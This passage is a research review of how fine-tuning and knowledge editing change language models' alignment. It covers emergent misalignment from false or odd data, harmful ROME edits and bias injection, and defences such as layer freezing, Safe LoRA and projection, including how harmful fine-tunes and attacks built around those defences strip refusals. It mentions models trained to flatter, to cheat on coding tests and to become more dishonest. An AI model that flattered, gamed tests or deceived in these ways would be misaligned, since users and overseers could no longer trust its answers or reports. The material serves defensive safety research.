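If a model takes on the character of the kind of person its training data suggests, then data from opposite kinds of people should move it in opposite directions. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested this by training one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal, but their answers to political questions changed in much the same way. Both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion.

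This is a problem for a simple version of the account, though perhaps not a serious one. About 100 team names may be weak evidence of a speaker's politics. The original model usually denied having opinions, and both datasets taught it to state preferences bluntly. Some of the change may also be noise, because the trained models often contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense when Terry asked them to explain their answers.

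Gupta and colleagues raise another possibility, that unusual data makes a model forget some of its alignment training without giving it a new character. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and another on crude but harmless toilet-themed material. The first gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time and the second 4.5%. Neither dataset obviously suggests a malicious speaker, so some of what researchers count as emergent misalignment could be a general effect of unusual data.

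The size of some effects also needs explaining. A model can infer a speaker from examples in its input without any training, so Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training answers as a guide. These examples produced most of the shift that training did on economics, but the right-leaning examples had little effect on other subjects. Training evidently does more than reveal what the model would infer from a few examples. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) note rival theories based on ordinary learning from data and on the geometry of a model's activations in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*.

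In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour in every role, so what it learns spreads widely if training changes that default and stays local if training changes only a particular role. They taught two models four behaviours, such as flattery and cheating on coding tests, under 15 sets of instructions. The closer the model's activations under the training instructions were to its default, the more the behaviour spread to other instructions, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59.

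A model that learned to flatter under a "playful" instruction did so 26 percentage points more often under that instruction than under others. First training the model to respond to the playful instruction as it would by default cut the gap to about 6 points. A deployed assistant does most of its work in its default role, and this theory predicts that what a model learns in that role will spread furthest.

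### Falsehoods that a model does not believe

Training a model on harmless falsehoods, even wrong answers to school maths, can make it misaligned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in maths, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted by how wrong they were. After training on mildly wrong maths, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. After training on the most absurd maths, over 60% were misaligned, though the model lost little general ability.

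They then changed single facts that the model already knew. One dataset gave answers on the premise that Britain had voted to remain in the European Union in 2016. To measure whether the model still believed the truth, they used a probe that scores how true a statement appears to be:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false ones) / s

Here s is the spread of the scores on unrelated text. All the models repeated the falsehoods they had learned, but some still represented the truth as more likely. Across 12 facts, the models that kept more of their belief in the truth gave more misaligned answers. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. A fact about Pluto was the one clear exception.

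How the training data introduced a falsehood also affected the results. For one version, the researchers told a model to write answers based on a false claim and never admit that it was false. For another, they described a world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training. The second version made the trained model believe the claim more and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims.

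Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that misalignment comes from the inconsistency between what a model states and what it represents as true. This explanation is hard to separate from the inferred-speaker account, because a model could infer that a speaker who states known falsehoods is a liar, and the models trained on wrong answers did become more dishonest. The two sets of answers might also carry traces of the instructions used to produce them, since models can pass on traits through data that never mentions those traits, which is called subliminal learning.

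Wang and colleagues' results complicate the link between disbelief and misalignment. Training on obviously wrong advice caused slightly less misalignment than training on subtly wrong advice, even though the obviously wrong advice should have been harder to believe. Their grading may explain this, because it excluded absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on the obviously wrong advice gave more of them.

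### True facts

The evidence from true statements is more encouraging. In the single-fact experiments, models trained on the true version of the fact gave misaligned answers at the same rate as before. Training on correct advice was also harmless in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 accurate answers about food safety, written in a plain scientific style, and it gave no extreme answers to the open questions.

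The same food-safety advice made the model more credulous when it was written in the voice of a wellness magazine. On a credulity scale from 0 to 1, the model's answers to health questions rose from 0.10 to 0.59, whereas the plain version lowered them to 0.04. Some of this rise probably reflects tone, because the score also rose by 0.27 on control questions. But the model also became less willing to challenge users who described dangerous delusions, and its score for doing so fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Training on accurate content can therefore still change a model's behavior if the style suggests a credulous speaker.

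It may be harder to train a model to favor true statements without also changing its politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score text and help to train chatbots. They removed political content from four collections of true and false statements, then trained models of three sizes on each collection to score true statements higher. They then compared the models' scores for 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection.

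Differences in wording could explain the lean for one of the four collections, but not for the others. The lean was much stronger on labour unions than on climate change, and it reversed on taxation and the death penalty, so it doesn't only follow disputes over science. However, these models had no earlier political preferences to lose, so while the experiment shows how a learned preference for true statements extends to opinions, it doesn't show that new facts alter the opinions of a finished chatbot.

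*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) provides more direct evidence that ordinary training can alter a model's opinions. It reports significant changes in models' average political scores after fine-tuning on eight datasets for tasks such as summarising and answering questions. Those datasets teach skills and styles as well as facts, so the result doesn't show which of the three changed the scores.

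The reassuring results are limited because the models probably learned little that was new. GPT-4o had written the correct advice itself, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose facts that their model already believed. They did not test events after the model's training cutoff, which are what a deployed model most needs to learn. A model may be unable to tell a true update from a falsehood if the update contradicts what it already knows. A coding assistant that learns to repeat a function's new name while still representing the old one as correct could be in the same position as the model that learned to say Britain had stayed in the European Union. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether a model believes an update as well as whether it can recall it.

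## What knowledge editing does to safety and general behaviour

Fine-tuning gives a developer little control over what else changes when a model learns something. Knowledge editing is meant to be more precise. It replaces one fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, by calculating a small change to a few of the model's weights. Ideally, an edit would change nothing else, including the model's values.

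### How the main editors work

Each layer of a typical language model has a feed-forward part that ends in a weight matrix, W, which turns one list of numbers, k, into another, v = Wk. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of W as a store of keys and values, in which the key k represents a subject and a relation, such as "the latest Olympic Games were held in", and the value v represents the answer, "Paris". To replace the answer, an editor changes W so that the same key produces a different value.

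Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known editor, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME takes the key from the model's activations at the last word of the subject. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, it then uses gradient descent to find a value that would make the model give the new answer, and adds a correction Δ to W. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give the correction in a simplified form:

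Δ = (v₁ − Wk₁) k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁)

Here k₁ is the key and v₁ is the new value, so the part in brackets is the layer's current error. The correction has rank one, so every row of Δ is a multiple of k₁. Any other fact whose key overlaps with k₁ will therefore change too.

MEMIT, a later method from the same group, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It puts the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and the errors in a matrix R. It also uses a matrix K₀ of keys for facts that should stay the same, which editors usually estimate from about 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. For a first batch of edits, the correction to a layer is

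Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

This is a compromise between getting the new facts right and disturbing the old ones. Fang and colleagues designed AlphaEdit to avoid the compromise. They calculate a projection P that removes any part of a change that would affect the keys in K₀, so that ΔK₀ = 0. The correction becomes

Δ = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ holds the keys of facts from earlier rounds of editing, and the identity matrix I keeps the change small.

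Suppose a layer has two inputs, one output and weights W = (1, 0). It already stores a fact with key (1, 0) and value 1. A new fact has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 1.6, but the layer currently outputs 0.6 for that key.

- **ROME** adds (0.6, 0.8), so W becomes (1.6, 0.8). The new fact now gives 1.6, as intended, but the old fact's value has also risen from 1 to 1.6.
- **AlphaEdit** can change only the second weight, because the first affects the old fact. Without the I term, it adds (0, 1.25), and both facts come out right.

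If the layer also stores a fact with key (0, 1) and value 0, no free direction is left, so AlphaEdit can't make the edit. MEMIT changes W to (1.3, 0.4), which moves the new fact only halfway, to 1.1, and shifts the values of the two old facts to 1.3 and 0.4.

A real layer has thousands of directions, but hardly any are completely unused. Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if the sampled facts use it very little, so their protection is approximate. The protection also covers only what is in the sample. A sample of Wikipedia facts contains no refusals of harmful requests, so AlphaEdit's guarantee does not extend to safety behaviour. A developer could try adding harmful requests to the sample, since other researchers have used projection in a similar way to protect refusals during ordinary fine-tuning.

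### Loss of skills after many edits

Early editors could make only a few dozen changes before the model broke down. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, changed facts one at a time and tested the models' general abilities along the way. The table shows percentage scores on MMLU, where guessing scores about 25%. PMET is another editor of the same family.

| Model and editor | No edits | 10 edits | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 500 edits |
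|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 46 | 46 | 44 | 27 | 0 | – |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 44 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B, PMET | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 62 | 62 | 62 | 39 | 0 | – |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 62 | 63 | 63 | 62 | 25 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B, PMET | 62 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scores can fall below the guessing rate because a badly damaged model produces blank or meaningless text instead of an answer. The decline is often sudden. The editing method PMET made 1,000 edits to Llama 2 with almost no loss, but it destroyed Mistral between the 10th and 20th edits. An older method called Knowledge Neurons (KN) ruined Llama 2 within ten edits. The model then answered a maths problem by repeating "in the English".

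Li and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that larger models suffer fewer side effects. After ten ROME edits to each of six Pythia models, the two smallest fell to zero on MMLU, while the models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters kept most of their scores. But the two largest, with 6.9 billion and 12 billion, dropped from about 26% to 2% and 3%.

AlphaEdit raised the limit considerably. After Fang and colleagues used it to make 2,000 changes to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer to the old one for 99% of the edited facts, compared with 64% for ROME and 66% for MEMIT. MEMIT did far better on an older model, GPT-J, where it reached 99%. Even with AlphaEdit, Llama 3's score on closely related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89% to 68%. For example, changing the model's answer about which country a city is in might also change its answer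 for a neighbouring city.

Suresh and Hariharan reproduced these main results and continued to 10,000 edits, testing the model after every 1,000. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and worsened after about 5,000. One reason may be that, as in the toy layer, each new fact leaves less room for later ones. AlphaEdit also worked less consistently on newer model families, which Suresh and Hariharan attribute to those families not meeting its assumptions about a model's internal structure. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, 92% of edits succeeded, but the score on related facts fell from 85% to 60%.

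A developer could therefore make thousands of edits to some models in 2026, whereas a hundred edits would have destroyed many models in 2024. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues edited facts one at a time, while Fang and colleagues edited them in batches of 100.

### Harmless edits and safety

Li and colleagues also report that a few dozen edits compromise safety, even in models with alignment training. They measured safety with TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test on common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which here required the model to classify statements as hateful or not. They did not measure refusals. After 20 ROME edits, the Llama 2 chat model's score fell from 30% to 29% on TruthfulQA and from 52% to 49% on ToxiGen. After 50 edits, its TruthfulQA score was 25%, but its MMLU score had also fallen, from 45% to 27%.

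After 100 edits, both safety scores had risen almost back to their starting values, although the model could no longer answer ordinary questions. Li and colleagues suggest that the scores rose because the edits had disrupted the model's knowledge. Many of the badly damaged models scored either 43.3% or 56.7% on ToxiGen. These figures add up to 100%, so each model was probably giving the same answer to every question. The tests can't distinguish a loss of safety from a general breakdown, and the small changes before the breakdown are weak evidence that editing facts alters a model's values.

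Suresh and Hariharan ran a more relevant test, giving edited models XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmful requests and harmless ones that sound similar. Large-scale editing with AlphaEdit weakened refusal behaviour in models that had started with good abilities. The same editing reduced scores on reading comprehension and common sense, so some of the lost refusals may be part of a wider decline. This is still a serious problem for developers, because a model can remain useful enough to keep in service while refusing less reliably.

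One of their two sets of edits, CounterFact, replaces true facts with false ones, such as the wrong city as a country's capital. Researchers like false facts because the model can't already know the new answer. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training a model to state things it represents as false can itself cause misalignment. A fairer test of updating would insert true facts from after the model's training cutoff, then measure refusals before the model's general ability declines.

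### Single edits with harmful content

A single edit with harmful content can change a model's safety behaviour without noticeably affecting its general ability. In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) inserted an unethical answer to one question on a sensitive topic, such as hate speech or weapons. They then asked the model other questions on that topic and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Averaged over six topics, the share of unethical answers from Llama-2-7b-chat rose from 28% to 59% after one ROME edit. On questions from other topics, it rose only from 31% to 34%. For the models with reported MMLU scores, editing changed the score by at most about a quarter of a percentage point.

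The effect was much smaller in the other tests. One MEMIT edit raised the same model's average rate of unethical answers from 28% to 35%. With ROME, Gemma 7B's average rose from 16% to 24% and Mistral 7B's from 30% to 33%, although Mistral's rate on fake news fell from 47% to 24%.

Each edit by Hazra and colleagues taught the model to answer a question it ought to refuse, so it trained the model to comply as well as teaching it a fact. They describe the inserted answers as "sensitive yet accurate information" and present the result as a danger of adding correct knowledge, but it does not show what would happen if an editor inserted a neutral statement about the history of a weapon. It does show that changing a small part of the model can affect its answers across a whole subject, which an edit confined to one fact should not do.

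A single biased edit can also increase a model's bias on other subjects. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) inserted one stereotyped sentence at a time and then tested the model's fairness more generally. Using ROME to insert a sentence biased about gender raised Llama 3 8B's bias scores for gender and also for race, religion and sexual orientation. Fine-tuning one layer on a biased sentence had similar effects, while placing the sentence in the model's input changed the bias scores much less. As in the experiments by Hazra and colleagues, scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

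Their measure of bias doesn't distinguish prejudice from guessing. One test question describes a woman and a man who are late for a meeting, and asks the gender of the secretary. The correct response is that the question gives too little information, and any other response counts as biased. A model with no stereotypes that guessed at random would therefore be scored as 100% biased. The edits replaced "unknown" with a definite answer, so they may have taught the model to guess instead of making it more prejudiced. Similarly, He and colleagues found that rewriting harmless answers as lists made a model less likely to refuse.

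The size of the effect also depended heavily on the sentence. Chen and colleagues averaged over five sentences for each type of bias, and in one case the standard deviation was 22 percentage points. They also inserted ordinary factual corrections for comparison, but used them to check general ability rather than bias. Measuring bias after such corrections would help show whether the spread came from the biased content or from the act of editing.

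More recent work has found the same pattern. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested several editors with false, biased and unsafe content. They conclude that such edits reliably cause wrong or unsafe reasoning while largely preserving the model's other abilities, which makes the damage hard to notice. A developer who checks an update only with tests of general ability could miss the damage.

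*CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME and other editors directly to moral judgments, taking the key from the phrase that describes an action instead of from the name of a person or place. The formula for the weight update Δ is the same in both cases. Editors have no built-in mechanism for distinguishing facts from values, so any separation depends on what developers choose to edit and protect.

### Reciting a fact and using it

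A model that learns a new fact should also know what follows from it. If it learns that a company has changed its chief executive, for example, it should know who to address in a letter to that company and who no longer runs it. Models edited with ROME often fail to draw these inferences. ROME's edits work in one direction, so a model taught that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle needs a second edit to learn that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark.

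Mao and colleagues measured how often an edit worked, how often it carried over to related questions (portability) and how often unrelated answers stayed the same (locality). For ROME on Llama 3 8B, the rates were 99%, 58% and 42%. The edits were too narrow to support much reasoning, yet they changed more than half of the unrelated answers. KN's locality on the same model was 96%, but only because its edits had almost no effect, and the model gave the intended new answers no more often than before.

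In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the difference between reciting a fact and using it. They used ordinary training instead of a locate-then-edit method, but taught the model one fact at a time. The facts were invented, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, then merged it into the weights before starting on the next fact.

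They then asked the model questions it had not seen in training. Some asked for the fact itself, and others required the model to use it, such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid. Under strict scoring, an answer was correct only if it reached the right conclusion, in this example that the container would melt. Under lenient scoring, an answer that only stated the melting point was also correct. The difference between the two scores shows how often the model could recite a fact without applying it.

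The gap was 27.4 percentage points when training repeated the same sentence in two formats. It fell to 5.4 points when training used 24 varied questions and restatements, although none of them worked through a consequence of the fact. Training longer on the repeated sentence did not make the model apply the fact more consistently.

Models also retained facts better when trained on varied examples. After training on 20 facts, a model trained on repeated sentences answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 correctly. A model trained on varied examples, which in this experiment included some consequences of the facts, answered 46% correctly. For a second set of invented facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

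To find out why, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, varying the type of training for each stage separately. The model answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact correctly when the later training used repeated sentences, and 44% to 48% when it used varied examples. The type of training used for the first fact made no clear difference. A developer therefore can't ensure that a model remembers a fact just by teaching it well, because that also depends on how the model learns everything that comes afterwards.

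In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact after training on repeated sentences. The sentence stating the fact still kept a median of 69% of its original increase in likelihood. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. This resembles the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues found, although a higher likelihood does not prove that the model could recover the fact.

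Learning these few facts also weakened the model's general abilities. After it was trained on 20 facts with varied examples, its accuracy on a 100-question test of maths, general knowledge and following formats fell from 81% to 62%. O'Neill and colleagues did not test refusals, but a decline this broad would probably affect safety behaviour too. The facts mostly contradicted what the model already knew, which may have made them more disruptive than ordinary news.

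An earlier version of the study, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), tracked facts as a model learned 20 to 100 more in sequence. It reports that no method tested kept the earlier facts reachable, and recommends supplying a fact in the model's input when the fact has to last or combine with others. Some editing methods similarly keep new facts in a separate memory.

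### The cost of making an edit useful

These results suggest a dilemma for anyone who wants to update a model's facts while keeping its values fixed. A narrow edit may leave the model able to recite a fact but not reason with it, while a useful edit has to affect many other answers, some of which may involve safety.

In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, training on varied examples made new facts more useful and also preserved more of the earlier ones. Across 15 combinations of data and training method, models with a larger gap between reciting a fact and using it tended to retain less (a correlation of −0.68). Part of the benefit may have come from smaller changes to the weights, since training on varied examples changed them less than training on one repeated sentence. Better training data might therefore reduce the damage without making new facts less useful.

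The developer would still have to decide which answers an update should change. AlphaEdit needs a list of facts to preserve, and if that list includes an answer that the new fact should change, the projection will resist the change needed to make the model consistent. Similarly, an editing method that preserved every past decision to help or refuse would leave a model recommending two medicines together even after it learned that the combination is dangerous.

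## Tests of freezing layers and confining updates to chosen directions

Knowledge editors can be selective because they insert one known fact at a time. A developer who trains a model on a stream of new material can't calculate each change in advance, but can restrict which layers change or which directions the weights move in. Researchers who ran early tests of these restrictions reported that models kept refusing harmful requests. Later tests with better controls suggest that the restrictions protect against small amounts of bad data, and that some of this protection comes from changing the model less.

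### Freezing the layers that seem to matter

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, which reported a band of middle layers where models begin to tell malicious questions from normal ones, also proposes a way to protect that band. The method is Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT). Once the developer has located the band, training runs as usual, except that the program sets the gradient to zero inside it. For layer ℓ, the update becomes

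θ_ℓ,new = θ_ℓ − η m_ℓ ∇_ℓ L(θ)

where m_ℓ is 0 for layers in the band and 1 for all others. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this freezes layers 6 to 12 and leaves the other 25 free to change.

The frozen layers still perform the same calculation after training, but on different inputs, because the layers below them have changed. The layers above may also use the results differently. Freezing the band therefore does not guarantee that the model will still refuse.

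SPPFT's original tests used ordinary instruction data, which most closely matches everyday learning, and data containing a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour). According to Lee and colleagues' summary, freezing the layers largely preserved refusals that full fine-tuning destroyed. The paper also reports that the models did just as well on their new tasks.

### A re-test with harmful data

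In October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested layer freezing on six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They had already copied activations from a model that refused harmful requests into one that had stopped refusing, and measured how deep in the network they had to copy them before refusals returned. They then froze every layer up to about that depth (18 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B and 40 of 48 in Yi-1.5-9B) and trained the rest on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Freezing many layers might weaken training simply because fewer weights can change, so they also ran a control that froze the same number of layers at the output end of the network.

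Before training, the six models refused 91% to 100% of harmful test requests. After training with the freeze, none refused more than 4%, which was no better than the control. Lee and colleagues also tested the bands of layers that the original SPPFT paper gives for four models. Freezing those bands did little better, with refusal rates of 0% to 19% after training. The published band was not clearly better than an equally wide band higher up in any of the four models.

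Activation patching showed that freezing the early layers had moved the damage to later ones. After unrestricted training of Llama-3.1-8B, copying in healthy activations at layer 15 restored refusals. After training with layers 0 to 17 frozen, refusals did not return until layer 27 or 28. As Lee and colleagues froze more of the network, the total change to the weights fell to 55% of its unrestricted size, but the average change to each unfrozen matrix rose to 157%. Even when only the last layer could change, four of the six models ended up refusing at most 11% of harmful requests. The two OLMo models still refused 66% to 96%.

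The freeze made some answers safer without turning them into recognisable refusals, so refusal rates don't capture this benefit. Lee and colleagues also classified the answers as safe or unsafe using the model Llama Guard. For OLMo-2-13B, the unsafe share was 89% to 95% after unrestricted training and 23% to 63% with the freeze, while the control made no difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the freeze lowered the unsafe share only slightly, to about 90%. Across the six models, 30% of answers from the frozen versions were neither recognisable refusals nor unsafe, compared with 7% from the unrestricted ones. When asked for a program to steal a company's data, for example, one model wrote only that creating it would be highly illegal and unethical.

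### Accidents and attacks

Developers are more likely to accidentally include a few harmful answers in a large collection of ordinary ones than to knowingly train a model on 100 harmful answers. Lee and colleagues imitated this accident by training Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, of which 5%, 15% or 35% were harmful. The table shows how often the model then refused harmful requests, as a range over three runs.

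| Harmful share of data | No layers frozen | Lower 18 layers frozen | Upper 18 layers frozen (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

When 5% of the data was harmful, the freeze clearly worked, and the control shows that where the freeze was applied mattered. The freeze offers little protection against a deliberate attacker, who can use more harmful examples.

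The number of harmful examples may matter more than their share. When the data was entirely harmful, the same freeze still worked after five or ten examples but had failed by 25. If the number matters more, the freeze could fail in a deployed model that learned from 25,000 conversations, even if only one in a thousand was harmful. The safe number also varies between models. After 25 harmful examples, OLMo-2-7B with its freeze still refused at least 95% of harmful requests, while Tulu-3-8B refused 21% to 52%.

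Freezing the lower layers made the model learn the ordinary task slightly less well. Lee and colleagues measured the model's loss on unseen examples of the task, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the correct answers. In the 5% mixture, the loss fell from 1.94 before training to between 1.44 and 1.53 with no layers frozen, and to between 1.52 and 1.56 with the lower layers frozen. Using the midpoints of those ranges, the freeze kept almost nine-tenths of the improvement. The control learned the task best, with a loss of about 1.36, so the lower layers were evidently useful for learning the task as well as for keeping refusals.

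### Keeping the directions that alignment training used

Projection lets every layer learn but removes part of each update. *Safe LoRA* (2024) does this once, after a LoRA fine-tune has finished. It starts from the difference between a model's weights after and before alignment training:

V = W_aligned − W_base

In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, a matrix's fine-tuning update D becomes CD, where

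C = VVᵀ / σ₁²

and σ₁ is the size of V along its strongest direction. Suppose alignment training moved a matrix by 2 along one direction, by 1 along a second and not at all along a third. C keeps all of an update's movement along the first direction, a quarter along the second and none along the third. To limit the cost to new learning, Safe LoRA makes the replacement only where the cosine similarity between D and CD is below a threshold, τ. If an update moved equally along the first two directions, the similarity would be about 0.86, so a threshold of 0.9 would trigger the replacement and a threshold of 0.5 would not.

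Other projection schemes try to protect safety by dropping the part of an update that lies inside the safety subspace. Safe LoRA keeps that part and drops or shrinks the rest, on the assumption that the directions used by alignment training are safe. Experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues are discouraging for both approaches, because maths ability and harmfulness tended to rise and fall together whichever part they removed.

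Another weakness of Safe LoRA's assumption is that a projection treats a direction and its opposite alike. An update of −V would completely undo alignment training, but an exact projection would leave it unchanged because it lies entirely within the favoured directions. The weighted version would keep its strongest parts. This could matter in ordinary use, since one proposed cause of the damage from harmless fine-tuning is that models revert towards their pre-trained state.

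Safe LoRA also needs tuning. *SafeMERGE* (2025) applies it to four generations of Llama and Qwen models, searching for a suitable threshold between 0.1 and 1.0. For Qwen-2, it builds the subspace in two ways, one using the base model and the other using a model trained on 500 safety examples. Most of the projections were identical, and the differences mainly affected which threshold to use. But an off-the-shelf instruction-tuned model was not sufficient, so the developer still has to carefully choose the models used to estimate the subspace.

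Lee and colleagues tested their version on Llama-3.1-8B after two ordinary fine-tunes on 100 harmful examples. One trained all seven types of weight matrix for five passes, and the other trained only the four attention matrices for three. To test whether direction mattered, they also shrank each original update to the size it would have had after projection, without changing its direction. The undamaged model refused 92% to 96% of harmful requests.

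| Repair | Share of update's size left | Refusals, all matrices | Refusals, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Projection, τ = 0.5 | 28–79% | 0–4% | 0% |
| Projection, τ = 0.7 | 17–31% | 52–80% | 6–12% |
| Projection, τ = 1 | 8–17% | 88–96% | 80–94% |
| Shrinking only | 8–17% | 48–78% | 28–70% |

Projection did better than shrinking the update, so the directions carry some information about safety. But shrinking alone produced much of the recovery, and projection worked well in both cases only when it removed more than four-fifths of the update. If new knowledge shrank in the same proportion, a deployed model would lose much of what it had just learned.

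*CSULoRA* (2026) tries to reduce this drawback. It keeps the part of an update that lies fully inside the estimated safety subspace and shrinks the rest instead of deleting it. In the simplest version of such a scheme, the developer replaces the original update D with the update X that minimises ‖X − D‖² + λ‖X_out‖², where X_out is the part of X outside the subspace. The solution divides the outside part of D by 1 + λ, so λ = 1 halves it and a very large λ nearly deletes it. The developer can choose a compromise by adjusting λ, but any compromise will be poor if harmful and useful learning lie in the same directions.

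### Removing an update's largest directions

Lee and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no safety subspace, removing the two directions along which each matrix's update was largest. After short fine-tunes on harmful data, this brought refusal rates back to between 76% and 100% in four models. Training more matrices or training for longer weakened the repair in Llama-3.1-8B, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded completely.

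How much learning this repair appears to undo depends on how learning is measured. In nine fine-tunes on mixed data, Lee and colleagues removed just enough directions to bring back most refusals. The models kept 98% of their improvement in the probability they gave the correct answers, but only 28% of their improvement on a test of how closely their own written answers matched the correct ones.

From their results, Lee and colleagues derive five checks for a defence of this kind:

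- Test it against an attacker who knows how it works. Freezing and the removal of the two largest directions both fell to 0% refusal.
- Report the range in which it works. The Llama freeze held at five harmful examples and failed by 100.
- Test harmless requests too. One repair to a Qwen model restored 98% of refusals, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, having refused none before.
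- Compare it with an equally large change that ignores the supposed location of safety. Shrinking did as well as projection after both of the attacks designed around the largest-directions repair.
- Give the developer a way to notice failure. A detector based on the shape of the update missed 11 of the 14 cases in which that repair failed.

Only the first check assumes an attacker. Ten of the 11 cases the detector missed were ordinary fine-tunes, so a developer could overlook a failure that nobody had tried to hide.

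### Protecting outputs and protecting losses

A null-space constraint protects what a layer computes on chosen inputs. AlphaEdit uses one to protect a sample of facts. To protect refusals in the same way, a developer could run harmful requests and their refusals through the model, and record the inputs to each weight matrix as the columns of a matrix K. Training could then make only changes that satisfy

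ΔK = 0, so that (W + Δ)K = WK

If every trained matrix satisfies its own constraint, the first layer produces the same outputs on the recorded text as it did before training. The second layer then receives the same inputs, and so on up to the last layer, so the model's behaviour on that text stays the same no matter how much the weights change.

The guarantee covers only the recorded text. A new request for malware will produce somewhat different activations, so the model's response to it can still change. Recording more requests improves the coverage but leaves fewer free directions for learning. Since a real layer has hardly any completely unused directions, a practical version of the method has to accept small errors, which can grow from one layer to the next.

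Orthogonal-gradient methods protect the loss on chosen examples. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use one to stop safety training from damaging a model's other abilities. They take small datasets that represent abilities such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness, and calculate one gradient for each. With U built from these gradients, the projection formula turns each safety gradient into

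g̃_safe = g_safe − UUᵀ g_safe

Sun and colleagues therefore project safety gradients away from general-ability gradients. To protect values from new knowledge, a developer would need to do the reverse and project the new-knowledge gradient, g_new, away from safety gradients. The resulting update is g_new − U_sU_sᵀg_new, with U_s built from gradients on examples of safety behaviour. The algebra is the same, but they did not test that version.

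The original version reportedly produced better results than ordinary safety training. After two stages of safety training, the average gain across tests of safety and general ability rose from 34% to 43% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 20% to 33% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The average combines both kinds of test, so it does not show how much of the gain came from preserving old abilities.

Each dataset contributes only one gradient, so the method protects only the average loss on that dataset. In the reverse version, a model could become more likely to help with fraud and less likely to help with malware while the average stayed the same. The projection also discards any part of an update that would have improved the protected behaviour.

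*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also studies how to add safety without harming skills. It compares the main directions of a safety update with those of the model's existing weights, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular. Safety training with LoRA usually scored below 0.1, while training all the weights generally scored above 0.4. The paper concludes that LoRA creates a nearly separate safety subspace. But it compares only eight directions from each side, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions two random sets of eight would typically score about 0.04. The low score shows that the update had little overlap with the model's strongest directions, which would be true of almost any small update. Later training on new facts might also have little overlap with those directions and still disturb safety.

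### The curved path

Springer and colleagues argue that steering updates away from sensitive directions protects a model only temporarily, because those directions change as the weights move. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero, and its loss of refusal is 50(b − a²)², so it refuses perfectly whenever b = a². At the start, refusal is sensitive only to b, so a developer holds b at zero and lets a change. By the time a reaches 0.5, the loss is about 3.1. If the developer instead moves a to 0.5 in ten equal steps and recalculates the safe direction before each one, b rises along with a, and the loss ends at only about 0.03.

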